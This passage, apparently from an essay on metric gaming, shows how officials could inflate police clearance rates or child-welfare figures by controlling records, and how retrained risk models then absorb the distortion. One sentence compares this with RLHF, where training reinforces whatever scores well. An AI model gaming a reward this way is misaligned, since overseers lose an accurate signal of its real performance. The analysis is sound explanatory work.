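Officials can sometimes improve a number without improving what it measures, because they create the records. Suppose a city judges its police force by the share of recorded property crimes it clears, and the force clears 174 of 1,000. If it stops recording 200 of the crimes it can't solve, its rate rises from 17.4% to 21.8% without another arrest. A call screener who wanted an investigation could name an older sibling on the referral, since Allegheny's tool uses the highest score of any child. An agency under pressure to reduce removals could persuade parents to send a child to relatives informally, which would leave no court order to count.

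These examples are hypothetical, but they require only an official who has a reason to care about the number and some discretion over what goes into it. The process would probably be slower than RLHF, because officials have other duties and loyalties, colleagues may object, and an auditor can compare the records with hospital data or a survey of victims. In RLHF, the training algorithm compares vast numbers of answers and reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not anyone intended it.

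Changes in recording can also affect the next version of a score. If an agency begins to arrange informal placements for some families, those children count as cases without a removal when a developer retrains the model. The chance that real harm leads to a recorded reaction, *s*, then falls for those families, and the new model will rate similar children as safer even though nothing at home has changed.
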